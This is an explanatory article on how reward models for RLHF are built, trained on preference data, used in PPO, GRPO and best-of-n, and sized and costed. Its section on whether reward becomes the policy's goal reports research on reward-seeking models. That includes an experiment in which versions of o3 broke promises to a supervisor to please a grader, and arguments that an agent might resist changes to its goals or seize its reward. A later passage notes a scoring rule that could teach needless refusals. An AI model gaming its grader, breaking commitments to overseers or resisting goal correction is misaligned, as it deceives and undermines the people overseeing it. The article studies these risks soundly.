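Anthropic ran a similar cycle for about five weeks. It retrained its reward model and policy roughly weekly, then had crowdworkers talk to the new policy. This added many high-quality responses, which had been scarce in the earlier data, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies. The workers had probably improved during the project, which complicates the comparison. However, a further experiment that held the amount of data and the training settings fixed supported the same conclusion.

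Older comparisons can still be useful. Meta kept about 1.5 million public comparisons, although its own chat model had written none of the responses. These comparisons did no harm in Meta's experiments, and the researchers thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Developers who depend on public datasets can't refresh them for each new policy. For example, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on data from four public datasets, including HelpSteer3 and Skywork's 80,000 pairs. HelpSteer3's responses came from models that were popular in August 2024, and Skywork's pairs date from 2024 or earlier. A reward model trained on these two datasets learns from few responses like those of the models that developers now want to improve.

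### Labels written by AI

The first public datasets of general conversations relied on volunteers or crowdworkers, with few quality checks. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, two newer datasets from 2023, GPT-4 judged the responses instead. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia consider this better than poor human labels, but say it makes the quality of the data depend on GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the data.

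Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that GPT-4 chose the same response as Meta's annotators in 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of safety comparisons, while Meta's specialised reward models reached 63.2% and 64.5%. They had trained the reward models on judgments made under Meta's guidelines but only asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer, so some of the gap may come from GPT-4 applying different standards.

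An existing reward model can also provide the preference labels. Most of the pairs in Skywork's 2024 dataset came from Magpie, a collection in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. A reward model called ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected responses. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to reproduce ArmoRM's rankings, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from an 8B Llama model than to those from 70B models. They suspected a bias and lowered the smaller model's scores before choosing which pairs to keep.

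Skywork's results suggest that selecting pairs carefully matters more than collecting as many as possible. The researchers trained the same 8B model on three datasets and tested it on the original RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model scored 86.9 after training on an earlier public mixture of about 700,000 pairs, 91.8 on the 378,000 pairs Skywork selected from, and 92.5 on the final 80,000. About 5,000 of the selected prompts overlapped with the benchmark, but training without them raised the score slightly, to 93.1. The researchers were still unsure whether high scores on this benchmark meant that a reward model would train better policies.

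Nvidia's experiments provide more direct evidence in favour of human labels. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70B model on several datasets and tested it on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. When trained on HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset of 9,125 pairs judged by people, the model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. When trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, it scored 73.6% and 64.9%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the source of the labels may explain only part of the gap.

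### Combining human and AI judgment

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used a limited number of human judgments to guide a much larger amount of machine labelling. They started with existing pairs whose labels varied in quality. A language model wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice was and what to look for in a good response. Human annotators used these notes to check some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and for programming tasks they had a model run the code, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

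The researchers then trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data, and they retrieved three if it ranked the pair correctly but gave the right choice a probability of only 0.69. They labelled the new pairs by combining the answers of several language models, which used similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about 1 million pairs.

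The remaining tens of millions of pairs were processed without further human work. A pair was left unchanged if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models judged it again. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided an additional check.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process separately, using scores averaged over several benchmarks:

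| Change to the training data | Effect on the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| 12 million more pairs without curation | No improvement over the starting model |
| Pairs filtered by language models alone | +0.1 |
| Pairs filtered by people | +2.3 |
| Human-labelled examples added to the language models' prompts | +0.9 over language models alone |

How much annotators contributed depended heavily on the help they received. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them the language model's notes increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting them check facts with search engines and other tools, including language models, increased it to 3.2. The data used in the three conditions could itself shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so unaided human judgment may have made no difference.

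About 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the data were enough for an 8B reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters, and adding more curated pairs kept raising scores. This fits the 2024 result, in which Skywork's smaller selection beat larger datasets that contained many weak or inconsistent pairs. Liu and colleagues also took the pairs they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added the reversed pairs to the training data, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were evidently wrong, at least by the standards of these benchmarks.

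A preference label shows which response won but not why, so a reward model that writes out its reasoning can choose the right response for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) tries to get more information from each comparison by also using people's written critiques. It compared models' critiques with those that people had written for HelpSteer3. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. Training on human critiques helped, but they are expensive to collect and few datasets include them.

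Chen and colleagues had a language model write the explanations. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters evaluated each of about 109,000 public pairs, and the researchers kept only those where its judgment matched the existing label. This filter removes some labelling mistakes, but it can also remove pairs that people had good reason to label differently from Qwen.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

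Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, aiming for at least 75% agreement both on rankings and on which text was sensitive. The contractors hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer had wanted.

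Anthropic at first drew on an even narrower group, with about 20 crowdworkers producing roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were. Anthropic invited only US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied most of its data.

HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, who made an average of roughly 20 to 30 of the published dataset's judgments each. Nvidia required relevant degrees for scientific tasks, work experience for programming tasks and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks. Even with this broader group, minority views may not reach the reward model, because the filtering removes outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs.

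Different groups of annotators can teach reward models different preferences. Nvidia trained one reward model on its English and programming data and another on its data in other languages. When both answers were short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. A reward model trained on both sets of data did worse than either of them on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, probably because the groups had rewarded different things.

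AI-written labels make it harder to tell whose preferences a reward model has learned. GPT-4's judgments depend on its own training, which drew on the preferences of people the dataset's users can't identify. Reusing the same data also spreads one set of preferences across many models. In 2025, Liu and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring open reward models on RewardBench and found that 16 shared a base model or had trained on very similar data.

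## How the scores change the policy

The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program uses the score to calculate how much more or less probable to make each token in that response. The score is not part of the policy's input, and the reward model does not provide a better response for the policy to imitate.

### One training step with PPO

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning on separate exchanges, each with one prompt, one response and one score. Suppose the policy responds to the Moon-landing prompt with the answer about astronauts, and the reward model gives that answer a score of 1.2.

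The program then subtracts the KL penalty. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the policy's probability, subtracts the logarithm of the reference copy's, and multiplies the difference by β, a coefficient that developers choose. If the policy gave the word "astronauts" a probability of 0.5 and the reference copy gave it 0.25, the difference is ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that token is 0.07. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference copy does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward. The sum of these differences over a response, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which is never negative. If the penalties for this answer add up to 0.2, the reward is 1.0.

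PPO then compares the reward with the value function's prediction, and the difference is called the advantage. If the value function predicted 0.4 before the answer began and the reward is 1.0, the answer did 0.6 better than expected. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token from how the prediction changes over the response. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the policy writes "astronauts", that word gets much of the credit. If it falls during a later false sentence, the tokens there can have negative advantages even though the answer as a whole scored well.

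The program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. It usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the policy moves away from the version that generated them. PPO limits this movement by clipping. Meta used a clipping threshold of 0.2 for Llama 2. At that threshold, a token that had a probability of 0.10 when it was generated stops contributing to the updates once its probability rises to 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if its advantage is negative.

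Both the penalty and the clipping depend on exact probabilities. Huang and colleagues therefore switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token would get a different probability each time the program computed it.

### Replacing the value function with a group

PPO needs all four networks, and the value function is often about as large as the policy. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 to avoid needing a value function. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expected reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and typically a KL penalty, according to *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek added the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

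Suppose the four Moon-landing answers score 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.5. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.63. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.50, 0.24, −0.55 and −1.18. Training makes the two answers above the average more probable and the two below it less probable.

Subtracting the average suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, because it removes any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If the scores were 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, the best and worst answers would get advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, although the gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the reward model. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy.

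Every token in a response also gets the same advantage. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) points out that a group average, unlike a learned value function, can't assign credit within a response. A false sentence in the best of the four answers becomes more probable along with the rest of that answer. If answers with false sentences tend to score lower than answers without them, the error may average out over many groups, but this takes more samples. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question in its first experiments, on mathematics.

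### The policy that training aims for

PPO and GRPO are different ways of pursuing one objective:

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference copy

This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use as their starting point. For a response with score r, the ideal policy has

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

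where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, at the optimum, r − β ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to that response would improve the total. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential.

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives the worse one, which scores 0, with probability 0.7 and the better one, which scores 1, with probability 0.3. With β = 0.5, the worse answer's weight is 0.7 × e^0 = 0.7 and the better answer's is 0.3 × e^2 = 2.22. Dividing each by their sum, 2.92, gives new probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. The average score is then 0.76 and the KL divergence is 0.45, so the objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.54. Always giving the better answer would raise the average score to 1, but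 it would also raise the divergence to 1.20, so the objective would fall to 0.40.

A smaller β lets the policy change more. The better answer's probability rises only to 0.41 with β = 2 but exceeds 0.999 with β = 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so anything that spreads a reward model's scores further apart, such as the margin in Meta's loss, also weakens the penalty unless developers rescale the scores.

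The exponential magnifies the reward model's mistakes too. If it overrates a response by 1 point, the ideal policy's odds of giving that response instead of any other are e^(1/β) times what they should be, which is 7.4 times when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1.

Real training stops well short of the ideal policy. Meta rescaled the scores to a standard spread, then set β at 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for its larger ones. At 0.01, one extra point would multiply a response's odds by e^100, so the ideal policy would almost always write the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Meta ran only 200 to 400 rounds of PPO and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Both the penalty and the length of training therefore limit how far the policy drifts.

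Rearranging the formula gives a score for any response from its old and new probabilities. Direct preference optimisation uses this to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, needs no training. With the two answers above, best-of-4 returns the worse answer only if all four draws produce it, which happens with probability 0.7^4, or 0.24. It therefore returns the better answer with probability 0.76, the same as the ideal policy with β = 0.5.

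Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n moves from the original policy with the formula

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy, log n − (n−1)/n, by giving each response a rank u between 0 (the lowest score) and 1 (the highest). A single response is equally likely to have any rank. The rank of the best of n responses has density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1, and the divergence between these two distributions gives the formula. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so quadrupling n to 64 raises it only to 3.2 nats.

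Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In the two-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, while the true figure is 0.45. In their own example, with two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, for any n, because best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. This is usually the case for long responses but may not be for one-word answers.

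They also showed that the reward model scores the best-of-n response above a single ordinary response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. They cite other researchers' experiments in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. But best-of-n has to generate and score n responses for every user request. It also uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them makes no difference, whereas their size affects PPO.

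In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy writes several responses to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on it as if a person had written it. This training makes the improvement from selecting the best response permanent. Meta used this method alone through the fourth version of its Llama 2 chat model, then added PPO after it. Only the 70B model wrote responses, and the smaller models trained on the best of them.

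PPO samples each response from a policy that earlier updates have already changed, while rejection sampling draws a large set from one fixed version. At first Meta trained each new version only on responses from the version before it, and the third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. The reward model could only select from the responses it was given, so the policy could lose skills that were rare in the latest batch. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

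| Method | What it compares a response with | Networks | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The value function's prediction | Policy, reference copy, reward model, value function | Policy and value function |
| GRPO | The average of a group | Policy, reference copy, reward model | Policy |
| Best-of-n | The other n − 1 responses | Policy, reward model | Nothing |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The other responses to the prompt | Policy, reward model | Policy |

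### Turning several scores into one

All these methods need a single score for each response, but Meta had two for Llama 2. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

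Suppose an untagged prompt asks about mixing cleaning products, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous but detailed answer gets 0.10 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, and a vague but safe one gets 0.80 and 0.20. A simple average would rank the dangerous answer higher, by 0.525 to 0.50. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness can't make up for a failure on safety, so the dangerous answer gets its safety score of 0.10, and the vague one wins with its helpfulness score of 0.20.

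The rule depends on the safety model giving unsafe responses low scores. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. The rest would get their helpfulness scores unless Meta had tagged the prompt. On tagged prompts, the rule uses only the safety score, so a refusal that scores 0.99 gets a higher reward than a safe and useful answer that scores 0.95. This could teach the policy to refuse more often than necessary.

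Before PPO, Meta converted the chosen scores from the 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one and rescaled them to a standard average and spread. This made training more stable and kept the scores in proportion to the KL penalty.

### What a score cannot do

A score can affect the policy only through responses the policy has written. If a good explanation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, a group of 64 responses will include it about 0.6% of the time, and in the other groups the high score it would have received has no effect. The ideal policy has the same limit, since a probability of zero multiplied by any exponential is still zero. This is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning, which makes good answers common enough to be sampled and scored. Raising the temperature also helps by making the samples more varied. When Meta drew between 10 and 100 responses from its RLHF-trained model,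 temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 produced the highest scores.

A single score doesn't show which features made a response good. The answer about astronauts might score 1.2 because it uses simple words, is short or mentions pictures, and training makes all three more likely. Their effects can be separated only by comparing scores across many responses, and even that fails if two features nearly always occur together. Copying whole sentences, which some summarising policies learned to do, was a feature of this kind. PPO's value function can show where in a response the expected reward rose, but not why, because it learns from the same scores. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step of a mathematical solution separately, which narrows down where an answer went wrong.

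A score for a response to one prompt also affects responses to other prompts, because the same parameters generate them all. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. These wider effects can also be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the policy worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

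### Whether reward becomes the policy's goal

A reward model steers a policy by making some responses more probable than others. This doesn't mean that the policy tries to get high scores. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that algorithms such as PPO probably won't produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

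Turner argues that reward shapes a policy's motives but need not become one of them. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and early in training that processing is about rubbish and bins. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less rubbish. A robot that training has shaped to care about putting rubbish away therefore has no reason to press the button itself.

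Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and people don't single-mindedly pursue that. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that if a policy understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that strategy over time. The two strategies earn the same only if reward matches the task perfectly. Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task might match in the early examples, and an agent that had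 come to care about the task could then avoid experiences that would change its goals. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task differed only in extreme cases, such as the agent seizing control of its reward. With human feedback, however, they differ slightly almost everywhere, and a policy can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like.

Finnveden's point applies to reward models, whose scores differ from people's judgments on ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones. But a policy can benefit from those differences without reasoning about its rater. It can learn to write longer answers because longer answers have scored well, which would fit Turner's account.

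Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of an earlier paper on how training can produce models with goals of their own, said in the discussion that the paper already contained the main idea and that calling reward an "objective" was a matter of terminology. A later forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern for the view, opposite to Turner's, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One argument for this view is that a simple algorithm like PPO, which does no planning itself, can train a network that plans, and that planning could aim at reward.

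Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which relied on the robot learning about rubbish long before it could learn about reward. A language model learns about reward in pretraining, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

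Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

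| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, although it was weaker on some tasks. Reinforcement learning made little difference in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the result.

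These findings count against the idea that reward leaves no trace in a policy's reasoning, but they don't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the coding task, so the test includes no case where a model could get reward without completing the task. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as the extent to which a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The grader in their documents was also an automatic code grader, so they did not test whether training against a reward model fitted to human preferences has the same effect.

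Even a policy that responds to its grader might not be pursuing reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that these carry different risks.

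## How large reward models are and what they cost to run

The reward model scores every response the policy generates during training, so a larger one needs more memory and computing time. Developers have used reward models from about a thirtieth of the policy's size to nearly eight times its size.

### Documented sizes

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which makes sizes harder to compare. These models send each token through only a few of their many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model takes up, while the number that process a given token, called active parameters, determines how much arithmetic it does. In a dense model, every parameter is active.

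A reward model can be much smaller than the policy in total parameters but close to it in active parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with 106B total and 12B active parameters, trained by Amazon researchers. In the final stage they used a dense 8B reward model, which has about a thirteenth of the policy's total parameters but two-thirds of its active ones. In an earlier stage, which trained the policy to search the web, the answers were graded by a dense 32B model, which did more arithmetic per token than the policy.

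Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) was the same size as the policy whose responses it scored, and both were built on the same 340B base model. For Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), a policy of about 30B parameters, Nvidia used a much larger reward model, with 235B parameters, that writes out its judgments. This reward model runs only during training, so its size doesn't affect the cost of serving the finished policy.

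In the table below, each ratio is the reward model's size divided by the policy's.

| System | Reward model | Policy | Ratio, total parameters | Ratio, active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 6B | 1.3B | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 6B | 6B | 1 | 1 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 6B | 175B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 52B | 52B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Several sizes up to 70B; final choice not disclosed | 7B, 13B and 70B | Unknown | Unknown |
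| GPT-4, 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nemotron-4, 2024 | 340B | 340B | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2025 | 235B (22B active) | About 30B (3B active) | 7.8 | 7 |
| Rufus-Air, search stage, 2026 | 32B | 106B (12B active) | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Rufus-Air, final stage, 2026 | 8B | 106B (12B active) | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The ratios show no steady trend over time, and they come only from developers who chose to publish sizes. They can also vary widely within a single project. Anthropic's researchers used a 52B reward model to train policies with as few as 13 million parameters, making the reward model 4,000 times the size of the smallest policy. They compared these policies with ones trained against reward models of their own size.

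### Why OpenAI chose 6B

Ouyang and colleagues considered 175B reward models for InstructGPT and found that these could reach a lower validation loss, meaning they better predicted contractors' choices on new comparisons. But the larger models were less stable to train. This also made them a poor starting point for the value function, which begins as a copy of the reward model and keeps training throughout reinforcement learning.

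OpenAI also decided against larger reward models because a 175B reward model and a 175B value function would have greatly increased the computing that PPO required. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced policies as strong as those trained with larger reward models.

The 1.3B, 6B and 175B policies all used the same reward model and the same size of value function, which also made it easier to attribute differences in their results to the policies' own size.

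OpenAI also used the 6B model's scores outside reinforcement learning, to choose which supervised fine-tuning models to keep and which versions of two models trained on public datasets to use as baselines. Two of the researchers also competed to find an opening text that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions better. Each spent an hour searching, and the winning text was the one that earned GPT-3's answers the highest reward on a set of validation prompts.

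### Memory and arithmetic for a 175B policy

InstructGPT's networks stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The reward model is frozen during reinforcement learning, so it needs little memory beyond its weights, which take 12 GB for a 6B model and 350 GB for a 175B model.

Training a network takes about eight times as much memory as its 16-bit weights alone. Besides the 2-byte weight, each parameter has a 4-byte master copy, which preserves changes too small for 16 bits to record. The Adam optimiser, which OpenAI used, keeps two running averages for each parameter, typically at 4 bytes each. The gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, typically takes another 2 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB for a 6B value function and 2.8 TB for a 175B one.

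| Network | Bytes per parameter | With a 6B reward model and value function | With a 175B reward model and value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (175B) | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference copy (175B) | 2 | 350 GB | 350 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 12 GB | 350 GB |
| Value function | 16 | 96 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Total | | 3,258 GB | 6,300 GB |

The smaller set would need at least 34 graphics processors (GPUs) with 96 GB of memory each, and the larger set at least 66. Real runs need more because the networks also store intermediate results for the text they process.

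The amount of computation grows in the same proportion. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and training on it takes about six. For each token, a 175B policy therefore needs about 350 billion operations to generate it and 1,050 billion to train on it, and the reference copy needs another 350 billion, for a total of 1,750 billion. A reward model and value function of 6B parameters each add only 60 billion. At 175B each, they would add another 1,750 billion, doubling the total.

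This estimate covers PPO alone. The final InstructGPT runs also trained the policy on eight pretraining examples for every response it generated, to protect its other abilities. If those examples were as long as the responses, the larger reward model and value function would have increased total computation by only about 17%.

Scoring by itself took little compute. Each InstructGPT policy generated about 256,000 responses, and a prompt and response together could not exceed 2,000 tokens. Even if every pair reached that limit, a GPU sustaining 100 trillion operations per second could score them all with a 6B model in about 17 hours. With a 175B model, the same GPU would need about 500 hours.

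In the 175B case, the value function accounts for 2,704 of the additional 3,042 GB of memory. GRPO has no value function, so replacing a 6B reward model with a 175B one would raise the total by only 11%, from 3,162 GB to 3,500 GB. One of OpenAI's main reasons for keeping the reward model small is therefore much weaker for developers who use GRPO.

Adding a value function back to GRPO takes time as well as memory. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a learned critic lengthened training by about a quarter, even though it generated no text. A simpler critic based on the prompt lengthened it by about a tenth.

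### One pass or a written judgment

A scalar reward model takes less time to run than its operation count suggests. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies generation as the main bottleneck in this kind of training, because each token depends on the one before it. The policy has to run about 500 times in succession to write a 500-token answer, while the reward model processes all the tokens of the finished answer in a single pass. Even a scalar reward model as large as the policy can therefore score an answer much faster than the policy wrote it.

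A generative reward model loses this advantage because it has to write its judgment one token at a time. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *IRPM* by building three reward models from the same 32B model, with the same training data and hardware. One returned a scalar, one wrote a critique of a single response and then rated the response, and one wrote a comparison of two responses. During reinforcement learning, eight GPUs trained the policy and another eight ran the reward model.

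| Reward model | Scoring time per step | Reinforcement learning | Training the reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 133 seconds | 38 hours | 21 hours | 59 hours |
| Judge that rates one response | 210 seconds | 47 hours | 82 hours | 129 hours |
| Judge that compares two responses | 560 seconds | 108 hours | 60 hours | 168 hours |

The judge that rated single responses added 77 seconds to each step and made the reinforcement learning run 24% longer. It took the longest of the three to train, 22 hours more than the pairwise judge, but using it instead of the pairwise judge saved at least that much time within one run.

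Pairwise judges are slow partly because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgments, while rating each one singly takes only 16. Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by running a knockout tournament or by comparing every response with one reference response, but Song and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much using a single reference reduces quality.

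When the judge rated responses separately on a scale from 0 to 10, it gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight ratings of each response reduced ties to 0.47% but required eight times as many judgments.

*PaTaRM* (2025) found a similar overhead for another judge that rates responses one at a time. Using the judge instead of a scalar reward model raised the time per training step from 987 to 1,230 seconds (25%) with 8B models, and from 1,149 to 1,599 seconds (39%) with 14B models.

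The gap becomes much wider when developers want a reward for every step of a task instead of one for the finished answer. *PAIR* (2026) estimates the computing time for agents that take up to ten turns per task. A small experiment needs up to 20,000 rewards, which would take a language model judge about 2.8 GPU-hours, or half a second each. PAIR instead uses probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, and produces all 20,000 rewards in a few seconds. A larger run with about 770,000 rewards would take the judge more than 100 GPU-hours at the same rate.

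### Finding hardware for a judge

A reward model that writes text to score answers needs GPUs that the policy could otherwise use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of policies and reward models on mathematics problems in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*. For each pair, they looked for the fixed division of GPUs between the two models that processed the most text per second.

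| Policy | Judge | GPUs generating | GPUs judging | GPUs training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 7B | 30B (3B active) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 32B | 30B (3B active) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 72B | 122B (10B active) | 32 | 32 | 64 |

In every case, the judge needed as many GPUs as the policy needed for generation, between 25% and 37.5% of the cluster. The judge for the 72B policy had only about a seventh as many active parameters as the policy, so parameter counts alone would have been a poor way to estimate how many GPUs it needed. The length of a judge's output also affects how much computation it needs, and these judges could write up to 20,000 tokens about a response, while the policies could write at most 15,000. These pairs were used to test a computing system, so they don't show which sizes developers use in practice.

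Any fixed division of the GPUs wastes capacity, because the work shifts during each training step. At the start, the policy has finished few responses, so the judge has little to score. Later, most responses are complete and queue up for the judge, while a few long ones still occupy the GPUs reserved for generation. The GPUs reserved for training sit idle until the judge has scored a full batch.

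Zhao and colleagues built PivotRL, a system that reassigns GPUs between the policy and the judge as the workload shifts. It keeps copies of both models in the computers' main memory, so a GPU can switch jobs within seconds. Only the policy's copy needs updating after each training step, because the judge is frozen. Before each switch, the system estimates whether the extra speed will outweigh the work lost during the change.

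PivotRL processed 1.5 to 1.95 times as much text per second as the best fixed division. The policy reached the same reward and accuracy on competition mathematics in about 30 hours, compared with more than 50 for the older arrangements. Better scheduling can therefore remove much of the delay a judge adds, although the judge still generates as many tokens as before.

### The scorers behind Rufus-Air

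Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model, and trained it in eight stages using only public data and open-source components. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then mostly moved from rewards that are hard to exploit, such as checks on mathematical answers, to rewards that are easier to exploit. They trained against a preference reward model last, to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model's flaws.

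The judge in the web-search stage had to grade 512 attempts at every step, so the researchers limited the cost by using the 32B Qwen3 model and kept a stronger judge for the final evaluation. The 32B judge sometimes gave the same answer different grades.

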